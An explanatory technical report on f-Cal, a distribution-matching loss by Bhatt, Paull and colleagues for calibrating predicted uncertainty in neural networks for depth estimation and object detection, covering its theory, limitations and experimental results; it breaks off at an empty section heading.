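# f-Cal, a method for calibrated uncertainty in robot perception by Dhaivat Bhatt, Liam Paull and colleagues

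## Why a robot needs calibrated uncertainty, and where f-Cal came from

f-Cal is a loss function for training neural networks that estimate continuous quantities from camera images, such as the corners of a box around a car or the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A network of this kind can output a standard deviation σ with each estimate, to express how far off the estimate is likely to be. Those standard deviations are often wrong, and usually too small. f-Cal adds a term to training that pushes them towards the size of the errors the network really makes. The added term compares errors with standard deviations across a whole mini-batch, the group of examples on which a network trains in one step, where the usual loss scores each example alone.

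The method came out of Liam Paull's laboratory at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Dhaivat Bhatt, Kaustubh Mani and colleagues posted the paper, *f-Cal*, in September 2021. Bhatt and Mani contributed equally; the other authors are Dishank Bansal, Krishna Murthy, Hanju Lee of the automotive supplier Denso, and Paull. According to a footnote in Bhatt's master's thesis on the work, *Variational Aleatoric Uncertainty Calibration in Neural Regression* (2021), Paull had the intuition that calibration could work by matching distributions. Bhatt turned the intuition into a loss and tested it on object detection, Mani designed the synthetic experiments, and Mani and Bansal worked on depth estimation.

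The thesis is dated 14 July 2021. According to the same footnote, the work was then under review at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL 2021) as "f-Cal: Variational calibration of aleatoric uncertainty in neural regression". The description of the code repository, f-cal, still uses that title. Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2022) changed the title again and published the final version of *f-Cal* at the robotics conference ICRA in Philadelphia in May 2022.

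### The network as a sensor

A robot usually combines readings from several instruments. To do this by the rules of probability, its software needs a measurement model for each instrument, z = h(x, ν), where z is the reading, x is the true state of the world and ν is noise. For a laser range finder, engineers know h from the physics and find the noise by experiment. They choose a family of distributions, usually the Gaussian, take many readings of a wall at a known distance, and fit the spread of the distribution to those readings.

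Bhatt and colleagues want to treat a neural network the same way, as another sensor whose readings come with a trustworthy σ that planning and fusion software can use directly. The wall experiment doesn't work for a network, though, because a network's noise changes with the image. The near corner of a car in full view is easy to place, while the far corner of a car behind a van is partly a guess. A single σ would be wrong for both, and nobody can set up a separate experiment for every possible image. Running the network again on the same image doesn't help either, because an ordinary network gives the same output each time. Measuring the noise would require many independent labels for one image, and a dataset normally has only one. Bhatt therefore writes in the thesis that the dataset itself has to replace the controlled experiment, and the network has to learn its σ from it.

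### What a wrong σ does

The standard way to combine two independent Gaussian readings is to weight each by its inverse variance. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the rule from Bayes' theorem:

μ = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),  1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

*An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) derives the same weights by finding the weighted average with the smallest variance. Both derivations hold only if σ₁ and σ₂ are correct.

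Suppose a camera network estimates that the car ahead is 23 m away and reports σ = 0.5 m, but its errors in such scenes have a σ of 2 m. A radar estimates 20 m with a correct σ of 1 m. If the robot fuses the two estimates using the reported σ values, the camera gets four fifths of the weight, and the fused distance is 22.4 m with a claimed σ of 0.45 m. The actual σ is √(0.8² × 2² + 0.2² × 1²), or about 1.6 m, so the fused estimate is worse than the radar's alone, even though its claimed σ is smaller than either sensor's. With the correct σ of 2 m for the camera, the radar gets four fifths of the weight, and the fused distance is 20.6 m with a σ of about 0.9 m, slightly better than the radar alone.

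For braking, the predicted σ matters as much as the distance. A cautious controller might plan for a car two standard deviations nearer than the estimate. It would then count on 21.5 m of road with the overconfident σ, but 18.8 m in the calibrated case. According to the calibrated figures, there is a roughly 84% chance that the car is nearer than 21.5 m, in which case the overconfident controller has no safety margin left and brakes too late.

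Overestimating the uncertainty does less harm in this example. If the network reported 8 m instead of 2 m, the filter would nearly ignore the camera, and the actual σ of the result would be 0.99 m instead of the achievable 0.89 m. This helps explain the common fix of inflating a sensor's variance by hand. In *HiLO* (2025), a paper on merging object lists from several sensors on a car, one version of the filter adds variance for each type of sensor to offset overconfident readings, with the amounts tuned on validation data.

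A filter can also reject some bad readings itself. Gammelli and colleagues describe a test that compares the gap between a new reading and the filter's prediction with the gap expected from the reported variances, and rejects the reading if the gap is too large. The 3 m disagreement above would fail this test at a 99% threshold, because it is 2.7 times its expected standard deviation. A camera reading of 22 m would have reduced that figure to 1.8 and passed. In Gammelli and colleagues' example, rain makes a camera's readings fail repeatedly, so the system raises the camera's variance and relies more on the radar until the rain clears. This approach suits lasting faults but helps less when a network's reliability changes from one car to the next within a single image.

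Methods other than neural networks also have this problem. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026) examined four Kalman-type filters that track a robot's own motion, and found that the filters' 90% regions, which should contain the truth 90% of the time, almost never contained it.

A calibrated σ does not guarantee good driving either. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a simulated driving agent received information about how uncertain its disturbed perception was. As one would hope, it drove slowly during the disturbance and moved closer to the car in front once the information showed that perception was sound again. But it finished its task in only a third of the test trials under the kind of disturbance it had trained on.

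### What "calibrated" means

f-Cal addresses *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If several people draw a box around a half-hidden car, they will put the hidden edge in slightly different places, and collecting more images will not make them agree. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. A network trained on only three lorries will locate lorries badly until it is trained on more.

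Bhatt and colleagues assume that epistemic uncertainty is low and that the images a robot encounters resemble those in its training data. They consider this reasonable for the well-trained models common in robot perception, but it is a demanding assumption for a vehicle on public roads. If a network was trained only on dry streets, f-Cal is not designed to handle its first snowstorm. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a network that learns a mean and a variance includes all of its remaining error in the variance, and so treats it all as aleatoric.

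*Calibration* is agreement between stated and actual uncertainty: intervals that should contain the truth 90% of the time do so 90% of the time. Definition 1 in *f-Cal* makes this exact. Let s be the probability density that the network outputs for an image, and Y the true value. The network is calibrated if and only if, for every y,

p(Y ≤ y | s(y)) = ∫ s(y′) dy′, with the integral running from −∞ to y.

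A network is calibrated if, among all images for which it outputs the same distribution s, the share of true values below any value y equals the share that s predicts. For a Gaussian, this means that about 68% of true values lie within one σ of the predicted mean, and about 90% within 1.64σ.

Phan, Salay and colleagues (2018) give an example of the danger of miscalibrated uncertainty in *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task*. A car makes a hazardous move because its detector's 95% interval places a pedestrian on the pavement, when the interval is really a 50% one. They also measured miscalibration in a network that draws boxes around the faces of cats and dogs. For one edge of the box, the network was overconfident in its 40% intervals, which contained the true position only 20% of the time, and underconfident in its 60% intervals, which contained it 80% of the time.

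Definition 1 is hard to check directly because a network seldom outputs exactly the same distribution twice. Bhatt and colleagues therefore pool errors over many images and check whether the pooled errors agree with the predicted parameters. This check is weaker than the definition, because a network that is overconfident about hidden cars and underconfident about visible ones can still appear calibrated on average. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that even standard deviations drawn at random, independently of the errors, can pass a pooled test.

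*Consistency* is a weaker property than calibration. A consistent network is not overconfident, but it may be underconfident. The paper defines consistency as a one-sided condition, p(Y ≤ y | s(y)) ≤ c, where c is a confidence bound. The formula is rather cryptic if read literally, but the appendix clarifies the intention by noting that a detector can always be consistent by predicting very high uncertainty. For example, the camera that reported 8 m instead of 2 m would be consistent.

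Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A network could ignore its input and output the dataset's overall distribution of distances for every image. It would satisfy Definition 1 perfectly on images like those in the dataset, but it would be useless for driving. It lacks *sharpness*, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. Bhatt's thesis points out that a good forecast needs both calibration and sharpness, which is why f-Cal keeps an ordinary accuracy term in training alongside the new calibration term.

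### How the usual loss makes networks overconfident

Most networks that output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ learn them by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training labels. For N examples and Gaussian errors, leaving out a constant, it is

NLL = (1/N) Σᵢ ½ ( (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² + log σᵢ² )

The first term is the square of the standardized residual, z = (y − μ)/σ, which is the error measured in units of the predicted standard deviation. It penalizes a small σ when the error is large. The logarithm penalizes a large σ, so the network can't do well by simply predicting high uncertainty for every input. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the loss for a single example is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, σ² = (y − μ)².

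The network learns σ from its errors on the training data, and a large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, noise included. As the errors go to zero, so does the best σ. Jordahn and colleagues show that the pull towards zero strengthens as the variance shrinks, because the remaining gradient with respect to the variance grows as 1/σ². They call this variance overfitting. On new images the errors are larger, but the network has learned to output a small σ. Suppose it fits the training distances to within 0.1 m and learns a σ of that size. If it then misses by 0.5 m on a new image, the truth is five reported standard deviations away, which should happen less than once in a million cases. Levi and colleagues gave much the same explanation in 2019, and added that underconfidence can also occur, depending on how the model trains.

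Bhatt and colleagues instead argue that the NLL fails because it evaluates each example separately, and that only a constraint across many examples can produce calibration. Later work by Jordahn and colleagues casts doubt on whether such a constraint is necessary. They fitted variances with the same per-example loss, but on data that the network had not used to learn its means, and obtained uncertainty estimates competitive with those of networks that learned means and variances together. Reusing the training data seems to explain at least a good part of the overconfidence.

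Their remedy is a form of *post-hoc recalibration*, which corrects a model's uncertainties after training, usually with held-out data. The simplest form is *temperature scaling*, which multiplies every predicted σ by one fitted number s and leaves the estimates themselves unchanged. Levi and colleagues choose the s that minimizes the NLL on a held-out set. For Gaussian predictions, s² is the average of z² over that set. If held-out errors are typically four times the reported σ, then s = 4, and the camera's 0.5 m becomes the correct 2 m. In the experiments by Levi and colleagues, temperature scaling did about as well as much more complex corrections. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) likewise reports that it is simple and effective for networks that had systematically underestimated their uncertainty.

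Multiplying every σ by the same number s can only correct an error that is roughly the same everywhere. Suppose the reported σ is right for visible cars and four times too small for hidden ones, and the held-out set has equal numbers of each. Then s² = (1 + 16)/2, and s is about 2.9. After scaling, σ is nearly three times too large for visible cars, and the predictions for hidden cars are still overconfident.

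In the thesis, Bhatt objects to post-hoc methods mostly on practical grounds: they need a held-out set, tend to overfit it, and add computation when the robot is running. Temperature scaling adds only one multiplication per output, and overfitting is a minor worry with a single parameter. The need for held-out data is a real drawback, since labelled driving images are expensive and those set aside can't be used for training. f-Cal is meant to produce a calibrated σ for each image from the training run itself, without a held-out set.

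## How the loss works and what it guarantees

If a network's Gaussian predictions are right, its standardized residuals z = (y − μ)/σ follow the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), where N(a, b) is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. This holds however much σ varies from image to image. One image gives one residual, which is almost no evidence about whether its σ was right, but a thousand residuals from a mini-batch are much better evidence about the σ values as a group. f-Cal therefore uses a loss that penalizes the network when the residuals in a mini-batch, taken together, don't follow N(0, 1).

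### From a batch of errors to one number

Bhatt and colleagues compute the loss in four steps, which they set out as Algorithm 1:

1. Compute z for each of the N outputs in the mini-batch.
2. Draw K of these residuals at random, without repeats, and add up their squares to get a sum q.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are H sums.
4. Compare the mean m and variance v of the H sums with the values that calibration implies.

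Those values follow from the fact that the sum of the squares of K independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, whose mean is K and variance is 2K. For large K this distribution is close to the Gaussian N(K, 2K), so the loss compares N(m, v) with N(K, 2K). The example code uses K = 75 and H = 100, so m should be near 75 and v near 150. The method assumes that N is generally above 1,000. Detectors and depth networks reach that easily, because detectors score hundreds of candidate boxes per image and depth networks estimate depth at every pixel.

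The two tested versions of the loss measure the distance D between the two Gaussians differently:

f-Cal-Wass: D = (m − K)² + (√v − √(2K))²

f-Cal-KL: D = ½ log(2K/v) + (v + (m − K)²)/(4K) − ½

The paper describes both the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance as f-divergences, but only the first is one. An f-divergence depends on the ratio of two probability densities, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This error doesn't affect the method. A mistake in the appendix matters more for anyone reimplementing the loss, because the expanded formulas there omit the division by H in calculating m. The compact formulas above are correct.

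Training then minimizes a weighted total,

L = (1 − λ)·R + λ·D,

where R is an ordinary accuracy term and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The gradient of D reaches the network through the residuals, so standard software can train it without changes to the architecture. Bhatt puts the extra code at 10 to 15 lines.

If every σ is half what it should be, each z is twice as large as it should be and each z² four times as large, so m is 300 instead of 75, and v is 16 × 150 = 2,400. The Wasserstein loss is then 225² + (√2,400 − √150)² = 50,625 + 1,350 = 51,975. If every σ is twice what it should be, the loss is about 3,250, a sixteenth as much. f-Cal therefore penalizes overconfidence far more heavily than underconfidence of the same proportion. Even a perfectly calibrated network would have a nonzero loss, because m and v vary by chance from batch to batch. With 1,000 independent outputs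 in the batch, its average Wasserstein loss would be roughly 14.

The random sums turn out to matter less than they seem to. In a large batch, m is about K times the mean of z², and v is about K times its variance. Writing a for the mean of z² and b for its standard deviation, the Wasserstein loss is approximately

K²(a − 1)² + K(b − √2)².

Training code could compute a and b directly and skip the sampling, which mostly adds noise. K mainly sets the balance between the two terms. At K = 75, an error in a adds 75 times as much to the loss as the same error in b, and the KL version has the same weighting. The loss uses only the chi-squared distribution's mean, K, and variance, 2K, which are exact for every K. It therefore doesn't depend on the Gaussian approximation, which is Bhatt and colleagues' reason for recommending K above 50. If large K works better in practice, the heavier weight on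 a may be the reason.

### When a loss of zero means that every σ is right

Neither the paper nor the thesis contains a derivation of which networks reach a loss of zero. The one below, including the failures in the next subsection, is this report's own and ignores chance variation between batches.

D is zero exactly when z² has mean 1 and variance 2, or equivalently when E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 3. The standard normal distribution meets both conditions, but so do many other distributions.

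Suppose the noise really is Gaussian and the network's means are right. Let s = σ_true/σ_predicted, which may differ from image to image. Then z = s·ε, where ε is standard normal and independent of s. Since E[ε²] = 1 and E[ε⁴] = 3, the two conditions become

E[s²] = 1 and E[s⁴] = 1.

The variance of s² is E[s⁴] − (E[s²])², which is now 1 − 1 = 0. So s² has to equal 1 for every image, and every predicted σ is right. With Gaussian noise and correct means, a network can't balance overconfidence about some cars against underconfidence about others, even though the loss only uses pooled errors.

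Temperature scaling does not provide this protection. In the earlier example of visible and hidden cars, it made the average of z² correct but left σ wrong for both groups. With f-Cal, this error would increase the Wasserstein loss by about 33, because the variance of the sums would be about 325 instead of 150.

### How a network can reach zero with bad predictions

The result fails if the means are wrong. Suppose the true value is y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent and standard normal, and the network can determine x from the image. The best prediction is μ = x with σ = 1. A network that predicts μ = 0 with σ = √2 for every image also produces standard normal residuals, so its f-Cal loss is zero too.

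Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used this example in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They called it the climatological forecaster, after someone who predicts every day's weather from the historical record alone. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts, its 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.7% of the time, close to the ideal forecaster's 90.0%, but were 41% wider. Average NLL distinguished the two, at 1.75 for the climatological forecaster and 1.41 for the ideal one. In f-Cal, the accuracy term R distinguishes the uninformative network from the good one. The uninformative network has twice the squared error, so if both have the same value of D, the good network has the lower total loss for any λ below 1.

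Squaring the residuals also removes their sign. If every car is nearer than the network estimates but the error sizes have the right distribution, D is still zero, and again only R can correct the bias.

Non-Gaussian noise causes a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose the predicted means are right and the noise is uniform with variance 1, so it never exceeds √3 in size. Extreme errors are rarer than under a Gaussian, so z² varies too little. A network that correctly predicts a variance of 1 for every image gets v = 60 instead of 150 and a Wasserstein loss of about 20. It can bring the loss to zero by predicting a variance of 0.55 for a randomly chosen half of the images and 5.45 for the rest. These predictions give E[z²] = 1 and E[z⁴] = 3, but they are wrong for every image. The resulting 90% intervals contain the truth 70% of the time for the smaller variance and always for the larger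 one, compared with 95% of the time when the network predicts the correct variance.

Whether R prevents this depends on the choice of R. For object detection, Bhatt and colleagues use the NLL as R, and it is about 0.27 lower for the honest network. That outweighs the difference of 20 in D only if λ is below about 0.013. For depth estimation, R is an error measure that depends only on the predicted depths, so it does not constrain σ. f-Cal training starts from a network already trained with the NLL, which may keep σ close to sensible values but does not guarantee it.

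Noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian creates the opposite problem, because no choice of σ can bring the loss to zero while the means are correct. Laplace noise, which has more small errors and more very large ones than a Gaussian, has E[ε⁴] = 6 at variance 1. With correct means, the lowest Wasserstein loss that any σ can give is about 47. But the network can reduce the loss to zero by making its means less accurate. If it shifts each mean by 1.1 standard deviations, up or down at random, and raises σ to 1.5, its normalized errors have the right fourth moment and D falls to zero, while the squared error more than doubles. A trained network is unlikely to find this exact solution, but D still favors less accurate means, and R has to counteract that. Bhatt and colleagues also attribute the accuracy that f-Cal lost on real driving data to a mismatch between assumed and actual noise.

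The paper's appendix extends the method to other noise distributions. The network outputs the parameters of a different distribution family, and the training code computes u = S(y), where S is the predicted cumulative distribution function and y is the true value. If the prediction is right, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function to u then gives a standard normal z, and Algorithm 1 continues as before. According to Gneiting and colleagues, statisticians had used this transformation to test forecasts since at least 1985. The extension would remove the problems with uniform and Laplace noise if the chosen family were the right one. For real images the right family is unknown, and a network that ignores its input could still reach zero loss.

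### An earlier loss that compares whole batches

f-Cal was not the first loss to seek calibration by matching distributions across a batch. Cui, Hu and Zhu (2020), in *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, first train a network with the NLL. They then draw a random value ŷ from each predicted distribution and train the network further to make the collection of ŷ values resemble the collection of true labels. Their measure of resemblance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that is zero, in the large-sample limit, only if the underlying distributions are identical.

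The MMD therefore compares whole distributions, while f-Cal compares only two moments. But f-Cal subtracts each prediction from its own label before pooling, whereas Cui and colleagues pool labels and predictions separately, which discards the pairing between them. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, y = x + noise again, but a network predicts a mean of −x instead of x, with σ = 1. The pooled predictions have the same distribution as the pooled labels, so the MMD is zero. Yet the residuals have variance 5, so f-Cal's m would be 375 instead of 75.

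Cui and colleagues give a theorem that minimizing the MMD produces calibrated intervals as the sample grows. The example shows that matching pooled labels isn't enough, so the theorem holds only if the network matches the distribution for each input, which their loss does not enforce. In practice, the first stage of training probably prevents errors as bad as a reversed sign. On nine public datasets, their method had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared. For hourly bike rentals, it cut the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 5.4 percentage points with the NLL alone to 0.6, and slightly improved accuracy. The datasets were small, and the four that were not time series had at most 45,730 examples each. Bhatt and colleagues report that Cui's method failed to converge even on their simplest image task.

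### Can a loss on single examples produce calibration?

Bhatt and colleagues justify the batch-level constraint with a much stronger claim that is false if taken literally: that calibration "cannot be achieved by a loss function that operates over individual samples".

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. The logarithmic score, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, has this property. If p is the true distribution and s the predicted one, the expected NLL of s exceeds that of p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to s, which is zero only when p and s are the same. Gneiting and Raftery also note that fitting a model by maximizing the average of such a score recovers the true parameters as the data grow, provided the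 model family contains the true distribution.

Training minimizes the average NLL, so the network combines evidence across examples even though the loss is computed separately for each one. The NLL for a single example is lowest when σ² equals that example's squared error, but the average over many similar examples is lowest at the true σ. Suppose the true σ is 2 m for a certain kind of scene. Some errors will be 0.5 m and others 4 m, but over enough such scenes the squared errors average 4. The average NLL is then ½(4/σ² + log σ²), which is lowest at σ = 2.

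Experiments also support this. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) fitted a sine curve whose amplitude and noise grow along the axis. Networks trained with the ordinary NLL learned well-calibrated uncertainties within the range of the training data.

In practice, NLL training often fails to reach calibration when data are limited, the optimizer gets stuck or the assumed noise family is wrong. Seitzer and colleagues mainly study the optimizer problem. The gradient of the NLL with respect to a predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, σ². When a network fits some region badly, it raises σ there, which reduces the weight of those examples and slows further learning. In their simplest test, a sine curve with very little noise, a network trained with NLL still fit poorly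 after 10 million updates, while training on squared error found the best fit in 100,000. Under NLL, examples in the poorly fitted region carried about a hundredth of the weight they would have had if all examples were weighted equally.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 it is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the means train as they would on squared error. They recommend starting with β = 0.5. This loss also works on single examples, so at least this failure doesn't need a batch-level constraint. f-Cal may not fix the failure either, because the gradient of z² with respect to μ is also divided by σ², and a badly fitted region with a suitably large σ looks perfectly calibrated.

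With limited data, f-Cal does penalize one kind of overfitting that the NLL rewards. A large network may learn the size of each training error and set σ to match, which makes z² equal to 1 for every example. The sums in f-Cal would then have the correct mean but zero variance, giving a Wasserstein loss of 150 and an infinite KL loss.

The f-Cal loss doesn't prevent the overconfidence described in the previous section, which occurs when training errors become too small. f-Cal computes its residuals on the same data used to train the network's means. If those errors are a quarter of the size of errors on new images, a network can match σ to the small errors and reach a training loss of zero. Every σ will then be four times too small on new images.

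## What the authors' experiments found

Bhatt and colleagues tested whether the σ values that f-Cal fits to training errors also match the errors on new images. They used a synthetic task, where they knew the label noise because they had added it, and images from two driving datasets.

### The synthetic test

In the synthetic task, called Bokeh, a small network with three convolutional layers estimates the centre of the only red disc in an image of coloured discs. The other discs have random sizes and colours, and some cover part of the red one. Bhatt and colleagues made the labels by adding Gaussian noise to the true horizontal and vertical positions. In one version of the dataset, the noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every image. In the other, σ grows as other discs come near the red disc or cover it, much as annotators disagree more about half-hidden cars. The researchers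 ran each method from five random starting points.

Their main score is the expected calibration error (ECE). They divide the distribution that the residuals should follow into S intervals of equal probability and count how many of the P test values fall into each:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/P) · |nₛ/P − 1/S|

Here nₛ is the count in interval s. ECE(z) compares single residuals with the standard normal distribution, and ECE(q) compares sums of K squared residuals with the chi-squared distribution. All ECE values below are multiplied by 100, as in the paper. With 100 intervals, each should hold 1% of the residuals, and an ECE(z) of 0.5 would mean that the actual share typically differs from this by half a percentage point.

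ECE(q) increases far more when all the σ values are wrong in the same direction. With K = 100, the sums should average 100 with a standard deviation of 14. If every σ is 30% too small, the sums average 204, nearly all of them fall in the top interval, and ECE(q) is close to 100.

On the version with varying noise, ECE(z) was 1.73 for ordinary NLL training, 0.82 after temperature scaling, 0.79 for f-Cal-Wass and 0.56 for f-Cal-KL. ECE(q) was 91.8 for NLL training, 9.22 after temperature scaling, 7.99 for f-Cal-Wass and 9.21 for f-Cal-KL. Temperature scaling's single multiplier removed most of the NLL network's calibration error, so that error was evidently mostly one of overall scale. f-Cal-KL had a slightly better test NLL than temperature scaling (−1.76 against −1.70), but these values had a standard deviation of about 0.15 between runs. f-Cal did not reduce accuracy on this task.

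f-Cal's lead over temperature scaling on ECE(q) was larger when the noise was constant, with 6.8 for f-Cal-KL and 3.7 for f-Cal-Wass against 12.8 for temperature scaling. This is surprising because one σ is then right for every image, so temperature scaling ought to do especially well. Perhaps the NLL network had learned σ values that varied unnecessarily between images, which a single multiplier can't undo. The temperature-scaling result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 9.8 between runs.

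Isotonic regression, a post-hoc method that learns a curve mapping stated probabilities to actual ones, had an ECE(z) of 2.05, worse than the network it was supposed to correct. This result is also hard to explain. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can We Trust You?* that with enough held-out data the method is guaranteed to produce a perfect calibration plot, so either the held-out set was too small or something went wrong in the fitting.

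Bhatt and colleagues chose the noise, so they could have compared each predicted σ with the true one. Instead, they report scores that pool errors over all test images, a kind of test that even random σ values can pass. Levi and colleagues recommend grouping predictions with similar σ and comparing that σ with the actual errors in each group, but the f-Cal results don't include this check.

In one of two controlled variations using Bokeh, Bhatt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian label noise with Gamma noise but kept the Gaussian model. Gamma noise is skewed but approaches a Gaussian as its shape parameter grows. The further the noise was from Gaussian, the more accuracy f-Cal lost compared with a network trained for accuracy alone. This fits the earlier moment analysis of heavy-tailed noise. Bhatt suggests using the effect as a diagnostic, since the assumed noise family is probably wrong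 if calibration reduces accuracy. The result would be ambiguous, though, because too large a λ could also reduce accuracy.

Bhatt and colleagues also varied K. Calibration was good when K was above 50 and poor when it was 50 or less. They attribute this to the Gaussian approximation, but the loss doesn't depend on that approximation.

### The driving data

For depth estimation, Bhatt and colleagues started from BTS, a network from Jin Han Lee and colleagues' *From Big to Small* (2019) that estimates the distance to every pixel from a single image. They added an output branch for σ and trained on about 26,000 images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. They tested on 697 images from other scenes and repeated each experiment five times.

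For object detection, they used the Faster R-CNN detector with a 101-layer ResNet backbone to process the images. The network predicts the coordinates of two opposite corners of each box and a σ for each coordinate. Many detectors instead predict a box's centre and size, but converting those into a final box involves a nonlinear step, after which a Gaussian prediction is no longer Gaussian. They used 4,500 training and 2,481 test images from KITTI, and 2,500 training and 500 test images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. They used further validation images to fit the temperature and to decide when to stop training, so f-Cal also made some use of held-out data. The detection results include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

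One baseline is the calibration loss of Feng and colleagues, which adds |σ² − (y − μ)²| to the NLL for each example. This term pulls the predicted variance towards that example's squared error.

Bhatt and colleagues trained two NLL baselines for detection. For the one in the main comparison, they trained only the layers that output σ on the NLL and froze the rest of the network. They also trained the whole network, as practitioners normally do, but this gave much worse calibration. On KITTI, its ECE(q) was 93.3, against 5.37 for the frozen version. Using the stronger baseline in the main comparison makes f-Cal's improvement look smaller than it would against common practice.

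Several numbers differ between the paper's main table and its appendix. For example, the ECE(z) of Feng and colleagues' loss on KITTI detection is 2.33 in one and 0.233 in the other. The figures here follow the appendix, which matches the thesis.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | ECE(z) | ECE(q) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI depth (RMSE in m, lower is better) | NLL training | 2.85 | 2.39 | 99.9 | 3.40 |
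| | Per-sample calibration loss | 2.92 | 1.71 | 99.9 | 2.88 |
| | Temperature scaling | 2.85 | 2.36 | 99.9 | 3.36 |
| | f-Cal-KL | 2.91 | 0.074 | 22.5 | 2.00 |
| | f-Cal-Wass | 3.20 | 0.156 | 67.9 | 2.16 |
| KITTI detection (mAP, higher is better) | NLL training | 54.5 | 0.304 | 5.37 | 1.022 |
| | Per-sample calibration loss | 50.4 | 0.233 | 82.6 | 0.773 |
| | Temperature scaling | 54.5 | 0.315 | 4.13 | 1.021 |
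| | f-Cal-KL | 51.9 | 0.162 | 3.93 | 0.846 |
| | f-Cal-Wass | 48.0 | 0.115 | 0.70 | 0.914 |
| Cityscapes detection (mAP, higher is better) | NLL training | 38.3 | 0.224 | 3.50 | 1.069 |
| | Per-sample calibration loss | 39.2 | 0.163 | 9.68 | 0.999 |
| | Temperature scaling | 38.3 | 0.226 | 2.71 | 1.065 |
| | f-Cal-KL | 38.5 | 0.126 | 1.69 | 0.929 |
| | f-Cal-Wass | 37.2 | 0.104 | 0.83 | 1.007 |

Both versions of f-Cal had a lower ECE(z) and ECE(q) than every competing method on all three tasks. The improvement was largest for depth, where f-Cal-KL cut ECE(z) by a factor of about 30. It also lowered the test NLL by 1.4, several times the variation between runs. These results are on new images, so the σ values that f-Cal learned from its training errors generalized reasonably well.

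Temperature scaling had little effect on depth estimation. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to the size and complexity of the task. That seems less likely than other explanations, because the best temperature for Gaussian predictions has a simple formula and a large dataset makes it easier to estimate. More likely, the images used for fitting differed from the test images, the fit stopped too early, or a few very large residuals dominated the average.

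Depth also has the worst ECE(q) values. Even f-Cal-KL only reached 22.5, with a standard deviation of 13.7 between runs. Bhatt and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring pixels, which tend to share the same error, but the chi-squared distribution assumes independent residuals. This explanation works if each sum draws its pixels from one or a few images. Pixels drawn at random from the whole test set would seldom be neighbours, so the dependence should hardly matter.

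### What f-Cal changed in the detectors

ECE(q) is close to the quantity that f-Cal minimizes in training, so f-Cal has an advantage on this metric. The appendix also uses the Wasserstein distance, which is f-Cal-Wass's training loss, as a test score. On KITTI detection, this distance was 78 for f-Cal-Wass, 529 for f-Cal-KL, 743 for temperature scaling and 1,184 for the frozen NLL baseline.

These distances and the Kullback–Leibler divergences listed beside them still allow a rough calculation of the mean and variance of z² on the test images, which should be 1 and 2. The calculation assumes K = 100 for the test sums, which reproduces the published figures closely. On KITTI, the variance was roughly 20 for the frozen NLL baseline, 17 for temperature scaling, 11 for f-Cal-KL and 5 for f-Cal-Wass. The mean was within about 15% of 1 for all four.

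So the frozen baseline's σ values already had about the right overall size, which explains why temperature scaling made so little difference. But the baseline still had too many very large residuals, balanced by too many small ones, and f-Cal reduced this problem. This could be because the label noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian, or because the baseline's σ was too small for some objects and too large for others, but the pooled scores don't show which. On their project page, Bhatt and colleagues show a KITTI sequence in which f-Cal gives hidden cars a larger σ than visible ones. This is the right pattern, but a few images can't show that the σ values are the right size.

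Feng and colleagues' loss had the best test NLL on KITTI detection and, among the methods in the table, the worst ECE(q). The same calculation puts its mean z² at about 1.9, so its σ values were too small by a factor of roughly 1.4. Its low NLL suggests that σ nevertheless followed the difficulty of each object well. A single multiplier could have corrected the scale, but Bhatt and colleagues did not combine the two methods. Feng and colleagues did, on a detector that uses lidar, a laser range sensor. Their average calibration error was 0.115 with the loss, 0.059 with temperature scaling and 0.035 with both. (They calculated ECE from cumulative probabilities, so their numbers are not comparable with f-Cal's.)

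Isotonic regression did better still in that study, at 0.011. Bhatt and colleagues report that it did not scale to their driving tasks, and the thesis describes its running time as quadratic in the number of test examples. But Feng and colleagues' lidar tests also used KITTI, so the comparison lacks a strong competing method. Feng and colleagues note that isotonic regression has a drawback for robotics, because the corrected distributions are no longer Gaussian and are therefore awkward to use in a Kalman filter.

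### The cost in accuracy

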